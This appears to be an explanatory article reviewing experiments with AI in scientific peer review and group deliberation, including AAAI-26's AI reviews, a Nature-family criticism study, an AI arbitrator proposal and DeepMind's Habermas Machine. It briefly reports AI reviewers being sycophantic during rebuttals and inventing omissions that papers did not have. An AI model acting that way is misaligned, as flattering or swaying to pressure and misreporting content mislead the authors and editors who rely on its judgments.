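Even a system that wasn't supposed to contribute ideas contributed some. One reviewer complained that a paper about classifying images said little about other visual tasks. The system offered two sample questions about adapting the method, and the reviewer pasted both into the review unchanged. Thakkar and colleagues didn't report whether reviews of the same paper grew more alike, but their experiment is well suited to testing this. They randomly divided papers into groups in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for advice, so they could compare critique overlap across the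 groups.

Models can also advise authors directly. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 31,020 new arXiv preprints from 2024 and emailed AI feedback on about half of them to their authors. Those authors posted 12.55% more revisions over the next month than authors who got no email. Few authors revise a preprint in any given month, so this was only about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The increase was statistically significant among authors early in their careers and those outside English-speaking countries, but not among more established authors or those in English-speaking countries. This fits the hope that models help people who have nobody else to read a draft, although any email might have reminded some authors to revise.

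### One AI review for every paper

AAAI had a model write entire reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase in less than a day, for under $1 each. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticized and revised its own draft. The finished reviews were clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and didn't replace any human reviewer.

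The separate stages helped the system catch more errors. When the researchers had a model plant 783 errors in published papers, the full system caught 64% of them, while a single request for a review caught 43%. The survey results below are therefore a poor guide to the feedback a reviewer would get by pasting a PDF into a chatbot.

The 5,834 survey responses came from authors and program committee members, who each rated a human or AI review on five-point scales. AI reviews did better on six of nine measures, including the first five in this table, and worse on the last three.

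| Quality of the review | Which did better, and by how much |
|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | AI by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | AI by 0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | AI by 0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | AI by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI by 0.48 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | Human by 0.38 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | Human by 0.22 |
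| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human by 0.11 |

People chose whether to answer. The AI reviews' advantage was larger among authors than among committee members, perhaps because authors held low scores against the human reviewers, while the AI review could not get a paper rejected by giving it a low score.

Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Authors were less impressed, with 34.4% agreeing that it raised important points the human reviews had left out and 37.6% disagreeing. In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI reviews were bad at judging a paper's novelty and importance. They also mentioned nitpicking, misread equations and tables, and excessive length. Length matters because AAAI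 was already short of reading time and added 22,977 documents to read.

Since every paper got an AI review, AAAI had no comparison group and can't tell whether the reviews improved its decisions. It was probably wise to leave out the scores, though. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three recent models rate 300 ICLR 2026 papers. All three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none could distinguish the papers ICLR chose for talks from those it accepted only as posters. The human ratings did, but the comparison slightly favors them because ICLR had used them in making its choices.

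### Criticism by criticism

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 Nature-family papers. Unlike surveys, which measure whether people like a review, the study assessed whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
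|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer in the last column was statistically significant, but the other two models' leads were not. The models had an advantage because they could list at most five criticisms per paper, and a reviewer who has to pick five will leave out the trivial ones. Human reviewers listed almost nine on average. The researchers had also told the models to support each criticism with quotations, which nobody had asked the human reviewers to do.

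The scientists' most common complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of their fields' norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. An expert explained that physicists at CERN keep that information inside the collaboration and that nobody expects them to publish it. The models also reported omissions that didn't exist. Claude faulted a study of air pollution for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper described the correction in detail. But the models did read the code that came with a paper. This impressed one expert, who admitted to not doing it regularly because it takes too long.

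AI reviewers repeat one another much more than people do, so a second or third one adds less than the first. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a second human reviewer would have raised. Three models together raised 46%. If each model had a 27% chance of raising any given criticism, independently of the others, the three would have covered about 61%. Part of the shortfall must arise because some criticisms are easier to find than others, but the scientists also complained about the repetition.

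About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, though they were less often highly significant than the AI criticisms that human reviewers also raised. This strengthens the case for adding one AI reviewer to a human panel. If three AI reviewers replaced the panel, authors would miss more than half of the specific criticisms they would otherwise have received.

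These models are about a year old. The same researchers used the scientists' judgments to build an automatic test, and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better on it overall than Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4's criticisms met the standard more often than GPT-5.2's, but GPT-5.4 found fewer of the good criticisms that people had made. Newer models may be better at both.

### A model as arbitrator

In the designs so far, the model acts as an adviser or an extra critic. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu proposed in 2025 that authors and reviewers should stop trying to convince each other and try to convince an AI arbitrator instead. The Alignment Journal's organizers describe the reasoning behind their protocol, called DOGE, as a ranking of four tasks from hardest to easiest:

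1. Writing a paper.
2. Reviewing it.
3. Auditing someone else's review.
4. Judging a discussion in which both sides have presented their arguments.

A model could be able to do the fourth task long before it can do the second. Suppose a reviewer says that a paper never compares its method with a simpler one, and the authors reply that the comparison is in an appendix. The arbitrator only has to check whether the appendix contains the comparison the reviewer meant. It doesn't need to know which comparisons the paper should have included, because the reviewer has supplied that knowledge.

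Allen-Zhu and Xu concluded that the best models of early 2025 already did the fourth task reliably and were close to managing the third. Their experiments used one real ICLR 2025 rejection, far too little to establish how often an arbitrator would be right. The journal's organizers find the idea provocative but worth taking seriously. They compare it to a result in complexity theory, which implies that a limited checker can probably verify more by questioning a much more powerful party than by only reading a fixed proof.

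The comparison is encouraging only if the arbitrator is hard to sway. *ReviewerToo* (2025), which tested AI reviewers on ICLR papers, lists sycophancy during rebuttals among the reviewers' weaknesses. An arbitrator with the same weakness might side with whoever argued last or most insistently. In earlier experiments, model reviewers gave papers higher scores after polishing, so the side with better prose might have an advantage. If one model settled thousands of disputes, its mistakes wouldn't average out as those of different area chairs might.

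Researchers could test an arbitrator's reliability by collecting disputes in which the facts are already known and having it judge each one several times, varying who speaks last and whose text a model has polished. A reliable arbitrator would give the same verdict every time. Even a reliable arbitrator could only settle disputes of fact. It would have little basis for deciding whether a result is important, and its verdict would not account for objections that neither side had thought of.

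### The Habermas Machine

A mediator looks for a statement that everyone can accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a team mostly from Google DeepMind tested a mediator that they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of British adults, usually five people, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

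1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picked the leading ones.
4. The participants ranked these, and each wrote a criticism of the winner.
5. The system produced revised statements, and the participants voted again.

Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform a professional mediator. In a separate test, groups ranked revised statements higher when the system had received their criticisms than when it hadn't.

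People's opinions also moved closer together after the mediated discussions, which didn't happen when they only read one another's views. This may help a group act on a political question, but on a technical question it is good only if people move toward the right answer. The experiments couldn't test for that because they had no right answers to check against.

### Do group statements lose minority views?

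The 2024 results on minorities were mixed. Outside judges thought the machine captured the majority's view better than human mediators did, but saw no difference in whether the minority's view was included. Support for the majority position rose after the discussions. But *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that the first statements gave minority opinions about as much weight as the minority's share of the group, and that the statements revised after minorities had a chance to object gave them more.

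*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this held only on average across the experiments, so the minority in a particular group could still lose its influence. It proposes voting rules that would guarantee every sufficiently large minority some influence over the result, which would help a faction more than a lone dissenter.

Summaries of much larger groups do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarize them. The summaries consistently underrepresented minority views. A specially trained model scored the summaries and agreed only moderately with human raters, but the result isn't surprising, because a short summary of hundreds of opinions has to leave something out and these participants couldn't criticize a first draft.

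A more basic objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus can conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered toward consensus.

The objection is especially strong for technical disputes. Suppose four researchers trust a method for detecting lies in language models, and a fifth has found a model on which it fails. All five might endorse a statement that the method is "promising but needs further validation". That statement would represent everyone's attitude fairly but omit the failure, which is the most useful thing anyone in the group knew. A mediator for researchers should probably write down what each side believes, what evidence it relies on and which result would change its mind. Nobody seems to have tested such a mediator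 on specialists.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

In the more successful designs, people form their own judgment first, know which text came from a model, and can check its claims. The model's criticisms supplement human ones. Each of these features makes sense, but researchers have tested whole systems more often than individual features.

| Feature | Example | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
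| The person judges first | ICLR 2025 sent advice only after a reviewer had submitted a review | No comparison with advice given earlier |
| The model's text has a label | AAAI-26 marked every AI review | No comparison with unlabeled reviews |
| Readers can check each point | The Nature-family study required quotations | No comparison with criticisms that lacked them |
| The model adds to human reviews | AAAI-26 kept all its human reviewers | Overlap in the Nature-family reviews favors adding one AI reviewer, but nobody has run a live comparison |

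The case for judging first is based mostly on the co-writing experiments, in which suggestions influenced what people wrote about. NeurIPS took a different precaution when it offered authors AI feedback on their papers in 2026. Reviewers couldn't see the feedback, so it couldn't influence their reviews.

Quotations make a criticism easier to check, but the criticism can still be wrong. The scientists thought that 97% of GPT-5.2's correct and significant criticisms had enough evidence, but about one in seven of all its criticisms was wrong or unclear. Quotations also help little when a model claims that something is missing from a paper, because the reader still has to search the rest of it. A reviewing system could at least list the sections it searched.

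NeurIPS began a more direct test in 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without a model, use one freely, or use one with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method the reviewer used. NeurIPS is also recording the reviewers' conversations with the model, which should show how many of their criticisms came from the model. The organizers' description of the experiment does not include results.

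The NeurIPS experiment should help show whether guidance matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reviewers forming their own judgment before using the model. A future version could require half of the assisted reviewers to submit a list of problems before they get access to the model, and let the other half use it from the start. If the first group's final reviews were just as good and overlapped less, conferences would have an easy way to get a model's help without losing as much independent criticism.
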